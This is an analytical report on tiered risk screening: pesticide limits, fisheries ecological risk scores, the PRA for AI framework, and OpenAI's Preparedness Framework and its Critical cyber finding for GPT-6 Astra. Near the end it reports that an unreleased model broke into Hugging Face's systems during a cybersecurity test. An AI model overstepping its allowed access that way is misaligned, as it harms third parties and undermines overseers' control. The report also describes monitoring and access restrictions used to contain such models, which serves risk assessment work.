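Assessors have to apply both the acute and the chronic limit. Rico and colleagues found that the lower of the two tier 1 limits for each fungicide was low enough in 16 of 17 cases, but one miss in 17 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 25%. They left out fentin acetate, for which pond experiments gave only an upper bound on the safe concentration. Fentin acetate sticks to mud, and the researchers who ran those experiments thought that worms and snails had absorbed it there. The standard water tests don't cover that pathway, and the EU has since banned the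 substance in farming.

Tier 1 underestimated the risk of one pesticide, azoxystrobin. Its tier 1 limits were 1.6 and 2.0 micrograms per litre, but the pond limit was 0.5. Small crustaceans called copepods were very sensitive to it, but the effect on their numbers peaked only about nine days after exposure began. An acute laboratory test would have ended a week earlier, and copepods aren't among the standard test species.

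An earlier version of tier 1 had a worse gap. Brock and Van Wijngaarden (2012), in *Acute toxicity tests with Daphnia magna, Americamysis bahia, Chironomus riparius*, compared it with pond results for 31 insecticides. A hundredth of the harmful dose for water fleas was generally low enough for older groups, such as organophosphates, but not for neonicotinoids or most of the insecticides that disrupt insect growth. Water fleas are crustaceans, and neonicotinoids are far more toxic to many insects than to them, so even a safety factor of 100 could not make up for testing water fleas instead of insects.

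For insecticides, assessors now add another species, such as a midge larva, and the 93% in the table includes it. The margin is still thin for neonicotinoids and growth disruptors. Assessors should rerun this kind of check whenever a new class of substance appears, because a screen's good record is based on older classes.

### A middle tier that did worse

The acute distribution at tier 2 did worse than tier 1, even though it uses more data. For carbendazim, another fungicide, the acute limit was 1.3 at tier 1 and between 4.6 and 9.2 at tier 2. The pond limits were 1.3 and 1.7, so the tier 1 limit was sound and the tier 2 limit was several times too high.

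Testing extra species seems to have reduced the wrong uncertainty, because it shows how much sensitivity varies between species over only two to four days. Some fungicides act more slowly, and testing twenty species for four days doesn't show the effects on the ninth day. The assessor still gets to use the smaller safety factor. Rico and colleagues found that a factor of 20 instead of 6 would have protected the ponds from almost all the fungicides.

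In the tier's defence, animals may be exposed for longer in a pond than in a stream because pond water stands still. Concentrations at the faulty limits also had fairly short-lived effects, except for fentin acetate. A regulator who accepts effects followed by recovery might not count all of these limits as serious errors.

The ponds are also an imperfect standard because they usually contain no fish and their results need interpretation. In EFSA's *Peer review of the pesticide risk assessment of the active substance pyraclostrobin*, experts had to discuss whether the result of one such study was suitable. Brock also sat on the EFSA panel responsible for the guidance and took part in all of these checks. He has reported many misses, so there is no sign that he was lenient, but a check by outsiders would be useful.

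### One pesticide at a time

Topping, Aldrich and Berny (2020), in *Overhaul environmental risk assessment for pesticides*, object that the assessment treats each pesticide more or less on its own, while wildlife also has to cope with lost habitat, a changing climate and uniform farmland. No tier deals with this problem. According to *Experts call for overhaul of pesticide regulations* (2020), they trace it to rules from the early 1990s, when "one pesticide, one use" was the rule of thumb. Farmers now often use several products on one crop and spray again the next season.

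As with soil limits, which each cover one chemical, five pesticides could each pass at 80% of their own limits and together give the animals in a ditch four times the acceptable dose. A more detailed tier makes this worse if it raises each limit closer to the level that causes harm, because the tier 1 safety margin was also the only allowance for the other four pesticides.

Pond studies can include repeated doses of the same substance. In Brock's fungicide example, the researchers dosed the ponds three times at weekly intervals. But the studies don't normally include the next pesticide the farmer applies. This undermines the recovery option in particular, which can allow an effect that lasts up to eight weeks, because a population that needs eight weeks to recover may be exposed to another pesticide in the fourth.

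The evidence that pesticide mixtures cause much damage is indirect. In Popular Science's *Pesticide testing is flawed*, Topping says that biodiversity is declining but that researchers can't directly link the decline to pesticides. The pond comparisons can't help, because they compare the effects of a single substance in the laboratory with its effects in a pond. Neither the screen nor the pond studies used to judge it cover mixtures, so the two would agree even if mixtures were doing serious harm.

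Regulators have mostly accepted the criticism, part of which Brock had already made. In an interview with EFSA about the 2013 guidance, he explained that experts recommended the stricter threshold option because farmers may use several pesticides on the same crop. The stricter threshold leaves some margin for other products, though nobody has calculated how large that margin needs to be. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) describes EFSA's general methods for adding up exposures.

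Duquesne, Aldrich and colleagues, who include staff of EFSA and four national agencies, go further in *Advancing environmental risk assessment (ERA) of plant protection products* and propose assessing the farmed environment as a system. Fernandez-Agudo, Aldrich and colleagues set out a way to do this for whole landscapes in *Problem formulation and conceptual framework for landscape-based environmental risk assessment of pesticides*. Progress is slow even on narrower questions. New guidance on land plants, insects and soil animals is still to come. In June the pesticide panel endorsed a protocol for developing it, according to EFSA's *137th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026).

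### Everything a trawler catches

A trawler catches hundreds of species its crew doesn't want, and scientists have full population models for very few of them. *Ecological risk assessment for the effects of fishing* (Hobday, Smith and colleagues, 2011) describes a three-tier method for this problem. Hobday's team applied it to 31 Australian fisheries between 2004 and 2007.

Tier 1 is a workshop in which fishers, managers, conservationists and scientists go through a checklist of hazards, such as capture, anchoring and lost gear. They consider how each hazard could affect five groups: target species, other catch, protected species, habitats and ecological communities. For each combination, they choose the most vulnerable member of the group, imagine the worst plausible outcome, and score it from 1 (negligible) to 6 (extreme). If they disagree, they keep the highest score that is still plausible.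 They also write down their reasons.

If the worst case scores 1 or 2, the assessors can dismiss that hazard for the whole group without looking at its other members. A score of 3 or more sends the group to tier 2, unless managers decide to deal with the problem at once. Most groups went on to tier 2, including target species in 29 of the 31 fisheries and habitats in 21. Only one fishery, for squid, had all five groups dismissed. Some participants found it frustrating to spend time on issues they already knew were harmless.

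At tier 2, assessors score each species from 1 to 3 on seven features that affect how fast it can recover, such as its age at maturity and number of eggs. They average these into a productivity score, *P*, where 3 means slow recovery. Four more features give a susceptibility score, *S*: how much of the species' range the fishery covers, whether the gear reaches its habitat, whether the gear holds an animal of that size, and whether the animal dies after capture. A missing value counts as 3. The risk score is

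*V* = √(*P*² + *S*²)

The lowest possible score is 1.41 and the highest is 4.24. Below 2.64 the risk is low, and above 3.18 it is high.

A shark that matures at 12, lives for 30 years and bears a few live young might have a productivity score of 2.57. If it scores 3 on all four susceptibility features, *V* is 3.95, which is high. If it scores 1 on all four because the fleet rarely encounters it, *V* is still 2.76, which is medium. A fast-breeding fish with a productivity score of 1 can't exceed 3.16 even with the worst susceptibility score, so it never rates high, however heavily the fleet catches it. The rarely encountered shark and the heavily caught fish therefore get similar ratings, though only the fish is in any real danger from the fishery.

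Tier 3 is a quantitative model. Hobday and colleagues mostly used SAFE (Sustainability Assessment for Fishing Effects), which estimates the share of a population that the fishery kills and compares it with the share the species can sustainably lose. SAFE needs data on fishing effort but not on catches, so it is much quicker than a full stock assessment.

### From 600 species to 25

The trawl fishery off south-east Australia shows how much each tier removed:

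| Tier | Examined | Still of concern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five groups | All five |
| 2 | 600 species | 159 species |
| 3 | 411 species | 25 species |

The workshop dismissed none of the groups, so all of them went on to tier 2, which removed 441 species, nearly three-quarters of the list. Tier 2 also covered 158 types of seabed habitat, 46 of which were rated high risk.

Some of the 159 high ratings were plainly false alarms that assessors could explain without a model. Four seabirds rated high because data were missing. The Australian fur seal rated high because it breeds slowly and trawlers catch it in large numbers, yet its population was growing rapidly.

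The last row of the table doesn't follow directly from the one above, because tier 2 sent on 153 species, leaving aside six protected ones, but the team ran SAFE on 411. At least 258 of those were therefore not on tier 2's high-risk list. Hobday and colleagues describe the 25 species that SAFE flagged as coming from the 153. If so, tier 2 missed nothing that SAFE could find. Running SAFE on the other species also checked tier 2's dismissals, on a far larger scale than most organisations could manage.

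Managers have since closed some deep waters to trawling, partly to protect sharks. They planned to repeat each assessment every three to five years, or sooner if fishing expanded or the rules changed. AFMA (2025), the current guide from the Australian Fisheries Management Authority, still lists both the scoring method and SAFE for species with little data.

### Scores against stock assessments

Hobday and colleagues compared tier 2 scores with SAFE results for 1,164 species from six fisheries. The scores produced many false alarms and few false dismissals, as intended. But the two methods share much of their data, so an error in a species' range map, for example, would distort both results.

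In *Ecological risk assessments for the effects of fishing*, Zhou, Hobday and colleagues (2016) checked both methods more independently. They compared the results with official reports on which stocks were overfished, and then with full stock assessments, which use much more data.

| Standard | Method | Stocks | False dismissals | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official status reports | Tier 2 scores | 26 | 0 | 27% |
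| Official status reports | SAFE | 59 | 5% | 3% |
| Full stock assessments | Tier 2 scores | 18 | 0 | 50% |
| Full stock assessments | SAFE | 18 | 0 | 11% |

The scores never rated a stock's risk too low, but they rated up to half of the stocks too high. SAFE is much more accurate overall, but it underestimated the risk to about three of the 59 stocks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the scores may be too precautionary. Whether they are depends on how harmful it would be to underestimate a risk, and a false alarm adds little work if it leads only to a quick SAFE run.

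Zero misses in 18 stocks is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 15%. It also provides little evidence about overfished stocks unless the 18 included several.

Stock assessments can also be inaccurate, and Pew Charitable Trusts' *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025) reports research suggesting that many are. If they tend to overstate the health of stocks, some of the warnings counted as false alarms in the table were correct, and some of the stocks that both methods passed should have been flagged.

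### Scores against simulated fish

In *A quantitative evaluation of a qualitative risk assessment framework*, Hordyk and Carruthers (2018) used simulated fish populations, so they knew exactly what happened to each one. They chose 640 combinations of scores, spread evenly over the possible range, and built 100 populations for each. Every population went through 50 years of past fishing and 50 more at a fixed intensity. The true risk was the share of populations that ended up too small, for instance below half the size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

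Hordyk and Carruthers then split the true risk into low, medium and high at one-third and two-thirds, and checked how often the scores gave the right category. The standard method was right 67% of the time in the best conditions and less than 50% in the worst. They call this worse than a coin toss, which is a little unfair, since a random guess among three categories would be right only a third of the time. But the method placed only 22% of the medium-risk cases correctly on average, and the test assumed that assessors knew every feature of the fish perfectly.

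These percentages count both false alarms and false dismissals, so they can't be compared directly with the zero misses that Zhou and colleagues found. The pattern of errors is more useful. Scores below 2 and above 3.5 were fairly reliable, but between 2.5 and 3.5, where most real species score, the true risk could be anything from 0 to 100%.

The cut-off for low risk is 2.64, so species that score between 2.5 and 2.64 can get a low rating when their true risk is high. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would prevent most of these errors, but few real species score below 2, so the screen would rule out hardly any. The scoring method is probably safe for ruling out species only near the bottom of its range, and it is close to useless for ranking those in the middle.

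The simulations also explain some of the errors. The formula gives productivity and susceptibility equal weight, but susceptibility mattered more. The formula gives populations with the worst susceptibility and best productivity the same score as those with the reverse, but the first group had three times the risk, even in the case that best fitted the formula. The best single predictor was whether the gear catches fish before they are old enough to breed.

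Hordyk and Carruthers also tested an extended American version with 12 features, under heavy fishing. It was most accurate with only three of them and least accurate with all 12. Many of the others were irrelevant or repeated the same information, and every extra feature diluted the ones that worked. People who design scoring forms are usually tempted to add features because a longer form seems more thorough and nobody has to defend leaving something out.

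Hordyk and Carruthers conclude that assessors should simulate each fishery directly, because the scoring form already requires about as much information as a simulation. That seems right where somebody can build and check the model, but a workshop with a few days to assess 600 species may still have to start with scores.

Overall accuracy can also hide the errors that matter most. Free and colleagues built a quick method for judging fish stocks from catch data and a few other features. On stocks they hadn't used to build it, the method classified 74% correctly overall, but only 50% of the overexploited ones. On the stocks they had used to build it, the method correctly classified 62% of the overexploited ones.

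### What it takes to count mistakes

In both fields, researchers can compare the quick method's answers with those of a slower method that people mostly trust more. A tier 1 pesticide limit and a pond limit are both concentrations, so they can be compared directly. Brock and Van Wijngaarden require every tier to serve the same protection goal, since otherwise a disagreement might mean only that the tiers were protecting different things. The fish scores are harder to compare because Hobday and colleagues meant them as relative rankings. Hordyk and Carruthers therefore had to decide what probability counted as "high", and another choice would have given a somewhat different error rate.

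Pesticide and fisheries assessments also include many similar cases. Manufacturers submit much the same basic laboratory tests for each pesticide, and fisheries assessors score hundreds of species on the same form. Even so, the best checks covered only 17 fungicides and 18 fish stocks. In a field with five cases, each unlike the others, an error rate would mean almost nothing.

Researchers can check screening methods for pesticides and fisheries against actual harm. They can kill copepods with pesticide in a tank, and they can study the many fish stocks that fleets have depleted. Deliberately melting down nuclear reactors to test whether the screening questions would have caught the fault is not an option.

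The last requirement, applying the slow method to cases that the quick one dismissed, is easy to overlook, and there is usually no reason to pay for it. A company has little reason to run a pond study on a substance that passed tier 1 comfortably. Full stock assessments mostly cover valuable fish, while the scores are mainly for species that nobody sells. The published checks may therefore provide the least evidence on cases where a false dismissal would go unnoticed. The trawl assessors partly avoided this problem because SAFE was quick enough to run on nearly everything, including species dismissed at tier 2.

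## A tiered framework for AI systems: PRA for AI

AI has no equivalent of the experimental pond, so anyone who screens an AI system has to rely heavily on judgement. PRA for AI is a method for organising that judgement. Wisakanto and colleagues developed it at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a US non-profit, by adapting the probabilistic risk assessments that nuclear engineers use. Assessors use a spreadsheet to work through a list of an AI system's characteristics, think of ways each could lead to harm, and estimate how bad and how likely the harm would be. The spreadsheet turns each pair of estimates into a risk level from 0 to 9.

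### Eleven levels of depth

An assessor starts by choosing one of eleven Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs), each with a three-digit code. The first digit shows how finely the assessor divides up the system. At 0 they score broad groups of characteristics, at 1 they score groups but consider the individual characteristics (called aspects) within them, and at 2 they score every aspect separately. A middle digit of 2 means they also assess interactions between aspects, and a final digit of 1 means they also assess how harm could spread through society. The exception to this pattern is AML-008, a quick look at a limited range of groups.

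| | AML-008 | AML-010 | AML-120 | AML-221 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect groups | Scored, within a limited range | Scored | Scored | Replaced by single aspects |
| Single aspects | No | No | Considered | Scored |
| Interactions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Spread through society | No | No | No | Yes |

PRA for AI recommends AML-120 for a standard assessment. AML-010 is suitable for a first pass.

These levels resemble tiers, but there are no rules for moving from one to another. In PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, assessors choose the level before they begin, based on the organisation's requirements, its stakeholders' priorities and the kind of system. If an AML-010 assessment finds a scenario with a risk level of 8, assessors report the score and the assessment ends. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest that high results could lead to closer monitoring, extra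 safeguards or a halt to deployment, but no result requires assessors to reassess the scenario at AML-120. A developer who wants a tiered assessment has to add rules for when to do so.

### Ten groups, 61 aspects

The list of characteristics in PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has four categories:

| Category | What it covers | Groups | Aspects | Example of an aspect |
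|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | 5 | 32 | Inductive reasoning |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | 1 | 5 | Life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances | How the system connects to the world | 1 | 6 | Speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Where the harm ends up | 3 | 18 | Societal infrastructure and institutions |

Two further levels contain clusters of hazards and single hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues treat these entries as examples, so assessors have to add hazards that apply to the system they are assessing.

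The categories are uneven. More than half of the aspects are capabilities, with separate entries for "semantic knowledge" and "descriptive knowledge", while all dangerous expertise falls into one group. Knowledge of hacking and biology therefore shares a single result at AML-010, and a reader has to look up the scenarios to find out which one produced it.

For each entry, assessors carry out a bottleneck analysis. They suppose that this aspect of the system reaches its highest plausible level, hold everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. For "tool accessibility", an assessor of the water utility's pump agent would suppose that the agent can send commands to every device on the network. The assessor would then reconsider the chlorine scenario, which the utility had dismissed because the agent couldn't reach the dosing equipment.

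Assessors also consider two kinds of failure for every capability, area of knowledge and affordance. The system might do something harmful well, or do something useful badly. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the first kind to cause the larger harms, and point out that ordinary accuracy tests mostly detect the second. If assessors write at least one scenario of each kind, and one for every impact domain, they need 17 scenarios for the ten groups and 104 for the 61 aspects. At two hours each, as in the earlier screening example, that takes 34 hours for the groups or 208 for the aspects.

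Some dangers require two things at once, such as detailed knowledge of computer security and privileged access to a network. An assessor who changes one aspect at a time can easily miss these, so the levels with a middle digit of 2 add a grid for checking pairs. Ten groups make 45 pairs, and 61 aspects make 1,830. At ten minutes a pair, checking all 1,830 would take 305 hours. There are nearly 36,000 combinations of three aspects, and for those Wisakanto and colleagues advise starting from known or imagined threats instead of checking each one.

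### Severity, likelihood and the risk table

Assessors rate each scenario on a scale of six Harm Severity Levels (HSLs):

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | One of the scale's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
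| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

Similar scales cover job losses, environmental damage, social disruption and other harms. Most of the pump agent's outages would fall below HSL-1, so a utility would need to add lower levels of its own.

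The limits for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two) and rounding the results. The first limit above one death is 21, the next is 21 × 34 = 714, and the next is 714 × 55 = 39,270. The bands therefore get wider, from a factor of 20 for HSL-1 to about 140 for HSL-5. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI can cascade through society to very different scales.

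Two of the framework's figures look like mistakes. The first is the $40 billion damage limit for HSL-4. At HSL-1, 2, 3 and 5, the damage works out at $10 million per death, and the same rate would make the HSL-4 limit $400 billion. One of the framework's own examples of an HSL-4 harm costs $500 billion. The second is the job-loss figure for HSL-5, which is 15,000 people, compared with 12 million at HSL-4. An assessor who followed the scale literally would give 15,000 people being out of work for a year the same severity level as the Second World War.

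Nine Likelihood Levels (LLs) cover the chance that the scenario happens within the assessment period, which might be one year or five. Two reports are comparable only if they use the same period. Each level from LL-8 down to LL-1 covers a factor of ten in probability, and LL-0 is for practically impossible scenarios.

The scale gives examples from games and sport to help assessors get a feel for small chances, but some are at the wrong level. It lists a straight flush in poker at LL-5, a more likely level than the LL-4 it gives four of a kind, although a straight flush is about 17 times rarer. It also lists three double sixes in a row at LL-6, which covers chances between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, when the real chance is about 1 in 47,000. These errors are easy to correct, but they matter for people who use the examples to calibrate their guesses.

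The spreadsheet then looks up the risk level in this table:

| | LL-8 | LL-7 | LL-6 | LL-5 | LL-4 | LL-3 | LL-2 | LL-1 | LL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, at least | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | Practically none |
| HSL-1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HSL-2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
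| HSL-3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| HSL-4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| HSL-5 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| HSL-6 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

### One scenario at two depths

Suppose a company sells pump agents to 300 towns, and all of them run on the same AI model. The assessment covers one year.

At AML-010, an assessor considers the "reasoning" group and asks how poor reasoning could cause harm. They think of an agent that badly misjudges the demand for water on a public holiday. A hospital loses its supply and a patient dies, which is HSL-1. The assessor breaks the likelihood into steps, each assuming that the one before has happened:

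0.5 (the model misjudges a holiday) × 0.8 (staff in at least one town don't correct it in time) × 0.05 (a patient dies) = 0.02

A chance of 1 in 50 is LL-7, so the risk level is 4.

At AML-120, the assessor keeps this scenario but also thinks about single aspects and how they combine. One aspect of reasoning is inductive reasoning, which means drawing general rules from examples. One of the affordances is speed and scale. If all 300 agents have drawn the same wrong rule from ordinary days, they will make the same mistake on the same holiday. Water tankers that could rescue one town can't rescue 300. The assessor estimates that at least 20 people could die, which is HSL-2:

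0.5 (the model misjudges a holiday) × 0.1 (staff in most towns don't correct it in time) × 0.3 (at least 20 people die) = 0.015

This is still LL-7, but the risk level is now 5. At AML-221, the assessor would then ask how the harm might spread or grow. For example, utilities that have relied on the agents for years may have no one left who can run the pumps by hand.

A deeper tier usually lowers the estimated risk of contaminated soil, but a deeper AML is more likely to raise the estimate. AML-010 leaves out interactions and spread, and the report gives only the highest risk level, so any scenario that a deeper assessment adds can raise the result but not lower it. The result falls only if assessors revise an earlier score.

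A low result at AML-010 is therefore a weak reason to dismiss anything. A developer who uses AML-010 as a screen should set a low threshold for moving on to AML-120, perhaps a risk level of 3 or 4. It would also be sensible to send every group with a scenario at HSL-5 or HSL-6 to AML-120, however unlikely the scenario seems.

### Testing the table

The table has the flaw that Cox found in risk matrices generally. Take two scenarios at the lower bounds of their bands:

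| Chance | Deaths | Expected deaths | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 700 | 70 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.5 million | 350 | 6 |

The second risk is five times larger on average but gets the lower level. The common view that a possible catastrophe deserves more weight than its average size can't justify this result, because here the catastrophic scenario gets less weight.

Worse errors than this are possible, because estimates can fall anywhere in a band and the severity bands are very wide. The second scenario shares its cell, at risk level 6, with a chance of almost 1 in 1,000 of killing almost 500 million people, which is nearly 500,000 expected deaths. A 1 in 10 chance of killing 3.5 million people means 350,000 expected deaths but has a level of 9. So a smaller risk can end up three levels above a larger one, and only a difference of four or more is always reliable. If every scenario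 sat at the lower bounds of its bands, the earlier error would be the worst in the table, and a difference of two would be enough.

The table also poorly reflects large improvements at the top of its scale. If a developer reduced the chance of a global catastrophe from 50% to 2%, the risk level would stay at 9.

The likelihood scale has a gap near the bottom. LL-1 stops at 1 in 100 million and LL-0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so a chance of 1 in a billion has no level. Choosing between LL-1 and LL-0 makes no difference for small harms, but for a global catastrophe it decides whether the risk level is 6 or 0. An assessor should probably use LL-1 for everything in the gap and keep LL-0 for things like the scale's own example, a perpetual motion machine. Hardly anyone could show that an AI scenario has a chance below 1 in a trillion, and an assessor who chose LL-0 on a hunch would remove the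 scenario from the results.

### Reporting the highest level

The final report card shows the highest risk level for each group and the highest level overall. It has separate columns for interactions and for spread through society if the assessors studied them. Assessors can also sort the scenarios by the kind of damage to society, under six headings that include economic collapse and critical infrastructure failure.

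Reporting the maximum keeps a grave scenario visible. If a group has one scenario at level 8 and 49 at level 1, the average is about 1.1, which would make the group look harmless. Reporting the maximum also prevents assessors from improving a result by adding trivial scenarios.

But the maximum doesn't reflect how many other scenarios are nearly as bad. Suppose a group has 20 independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of killing 700 people. Each has a risk level of 6, so the group gets a 6. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and a single scenario with that chance of killing 700 people would have a level of 7. If the developer fixed 19 of the 20, the group would still get a 6.

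This differs greatly from nuclear practice, in which analysts add up the frequencies of all their accident sequences. The PRA for AI spreadsheet does produce a grid that counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a reviewer could use it to estimate a total. PRA for AI calls for reviewers to read the grid together with the report card and the written scenarios. However, a manager who sees only the report card will not know whether a 6 stands for one scenario or twenty.

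The maximum also tends to rise with effort, because a team that writes 100 scenarios is more likely to find a bad one than a team that writes 17. A developer comparing two systems should use the same AML for both and check that the assessors spent similar time on each.

### Breadth before depth

Wisakanto and colleagues accept that assessors can rarely have both breadth and depth, and they choose breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. They object that most current methods examine a few dangers chosen in advance. A model that shows no dangerous behaviour in testing may still be capable of it, since the testers may not have tried the right approach. If separate teams test for separate dangers, they may all miss one that arises from a combination.

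This argument is strong for the first tier of an assessment, where a scenario that nobody lists is never assessed. It is much weaker for the last tier, because a broad scan of the pump agent would probably have missed the sensor that both safeguards relied on. Assessors who use PRA for AI can draw fault trees or build Bayesian networks for selected pathways, but they have to decide for themselves which pathways need this analysis.

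Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities depend on each other. Wisakanto and colleagues do tell assessors to consider whether one step makes the next more likely. But finding out whether two safeguards share a weakness usually takes a close study of both, and a broad assessment leaves little time for that. Touzet and colleagues also object that most estimates stop at what a model can do, which is a source of danger rather than a measure of harm. PRA for AI does better on this point, because it gives every completed scenario a severity and a likelihood.

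Jackson and colleagues describe the framework as a foundation for more detailed models. Wisakanto is one of their co-authors, so this isn't an independent endorsement, but the division of labour makes sense. A developer could use PRA for AI to find the worrying pathways and then study a few of them in detail with models like SaferAI's for cyberattacks.

PRA for AI compares the framework with other ways of assessing AI, including benchmarks, safety cases and audits. The framework's developers gave probabilistic risk assessment the top grade on seven of nine criteria, a middle grade for level of detail and the lowest grade for objectivity. These grades deserve some scepticism because the developers were judging their own method, though they were candid in grading its objectivity so low.

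Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. AI may change faster than assessors can work, and assessors can't list behaviour that nobody has foreseen. Outside assessors often can't get the details of a commercial system, and people with a stake in the result may distort it. People also find it hard to tell one very small probability from another. This is a problem for the scale, which requires assessors to distinguish 1 in 10 million from 1 in 100 million.

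### Evidence so far

Nobody seems to have published a full assessment of a real AI system using PRA for AI. In 2025 the spreadsheet was still an early test version, and PRA for AI listed a detailed case study among its planned additions. Specialists from high-risk industries who commented on drafts liked how the framework breaks scenarios into steps and works both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They also suggested practice exercises to calibrate assessors. Their comments can help improve the framework but don't measure its accuracy.

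Wisakanto and colleagues leave studies of consistency between assessors to future work. Detailed outside criticism also seems scarce, perhaps only because few people have used the framework.

A basic test would not be very expensive. Two teams could separately assess the same system at AML-010, and a third could assess it at AML-120. Comparing the first two assessments would show how much the results depend on who does the scoring. Comparing them with the third would show how often the quick assessment gives a low level to a group that the fuller one rates as serious, much as the pond studies did for pesticides. Six systems with ten groups each would provide 60 comparisons, although errors within one system would often have the same cause.

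## How AI developers and EU law use quick and full assessments

PRA for AI has levels of depth but no rules for moving between them. OpenAI and Anthropic have written such rules for their own models, and the EU has written some too. All three sets of rules have to work even though developers often release new models faster than anyone can study them in depth.

The quick tier in these schemes mostly tests capabilities instead of scenarios. Testers check whether a model can do something that would make a catastrophe more likely, and leave estimating the chance of the catastrophe for later. Here, a model "crosses a threshold" when its score is high enough to cause concern. The word "passes" would be confusing because a high score is bad.

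### Automated tests and deep dives at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability to speed up AI research, and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches the High threshold if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping people with only basic training to make a known biological weapon, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must also have them during development for a Critical model.

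Before release, OpenAI runs every covered model through "scalable evaluations", automated tests that use few enough resources to repeat each time. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose beforehand to signal that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. On a virology troubleshooting test, for instance, 36 human experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

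Testers try to get the score that a determined attacker could get. They use the model's most capable settings, the best available tools and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release. In soil screening, by contrast, the tier 1 estimate errs on the high side. Model testing therefore needs another source of caution, such as a low threshold or a strict way of counting doubtful answers.

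The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which has three options:

- It can decide that the model has crossed the threshold and recommend safeguards.
- It can decide that the model has not crossed it and recommend no further action, if the scores stayed below the indicative thresholds.
- It can ask for a deep dive.

Every tier needs these three possible outcomes: act, dismiss or look deeper. A deep dive can include experts trying to misuse the model, laboratory studies, or tests by an outside organisation. OpenAI also wants periodic deep dives to check whether the automated tests are accurate.

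An indicative threshold is a weaker trigger than the time limits that US nuclear inspectors apply, because the group weighs all the evidence and can overrule a score. The group also decides when to request a deep dive on a model whose scores suggest Critical capability. This discretion is useful when a test is faulty, but it also lets the group explain away an awkward result. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

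### Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model, which was still in development. The company based this view on a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments.

OpenAI acted without waiting for a firmer result. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all the model's work as an agent. Acting first was right according to the earlier arithmetic on delay, and a pause is easy to reverse.

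OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, estimates that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as whatever was being monitored. The company's largest planned training run was also on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting to move to more secure systems.

Part of the slowdown came from an incident a few weeks earlier, when a different unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. Testing whether a model can hack can itself cause harm, a risk that the other fields in this report hardly have to consider when they do something like take a soil sample. A developer therefore needs some safeguards in place before the quick tier starts.

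On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the Critical threshold. Two days later OpenAI released it, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the deep dive that supported the finding. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but on a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Astra also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. Both attacks used zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

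One way to meet the framework's definition of Critical is to find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail. In tests by the outside firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges that used real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it never broke into a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Test conditions may explain part of the difference between Irregular's results and OpenAI's, because OpenAI's experts let Astra search the web and run up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular cut it off from the public internet. On this evidence, the Critical finding seems reasonable as a precaution, but the tests don't clearly show that Astra meets the definition.

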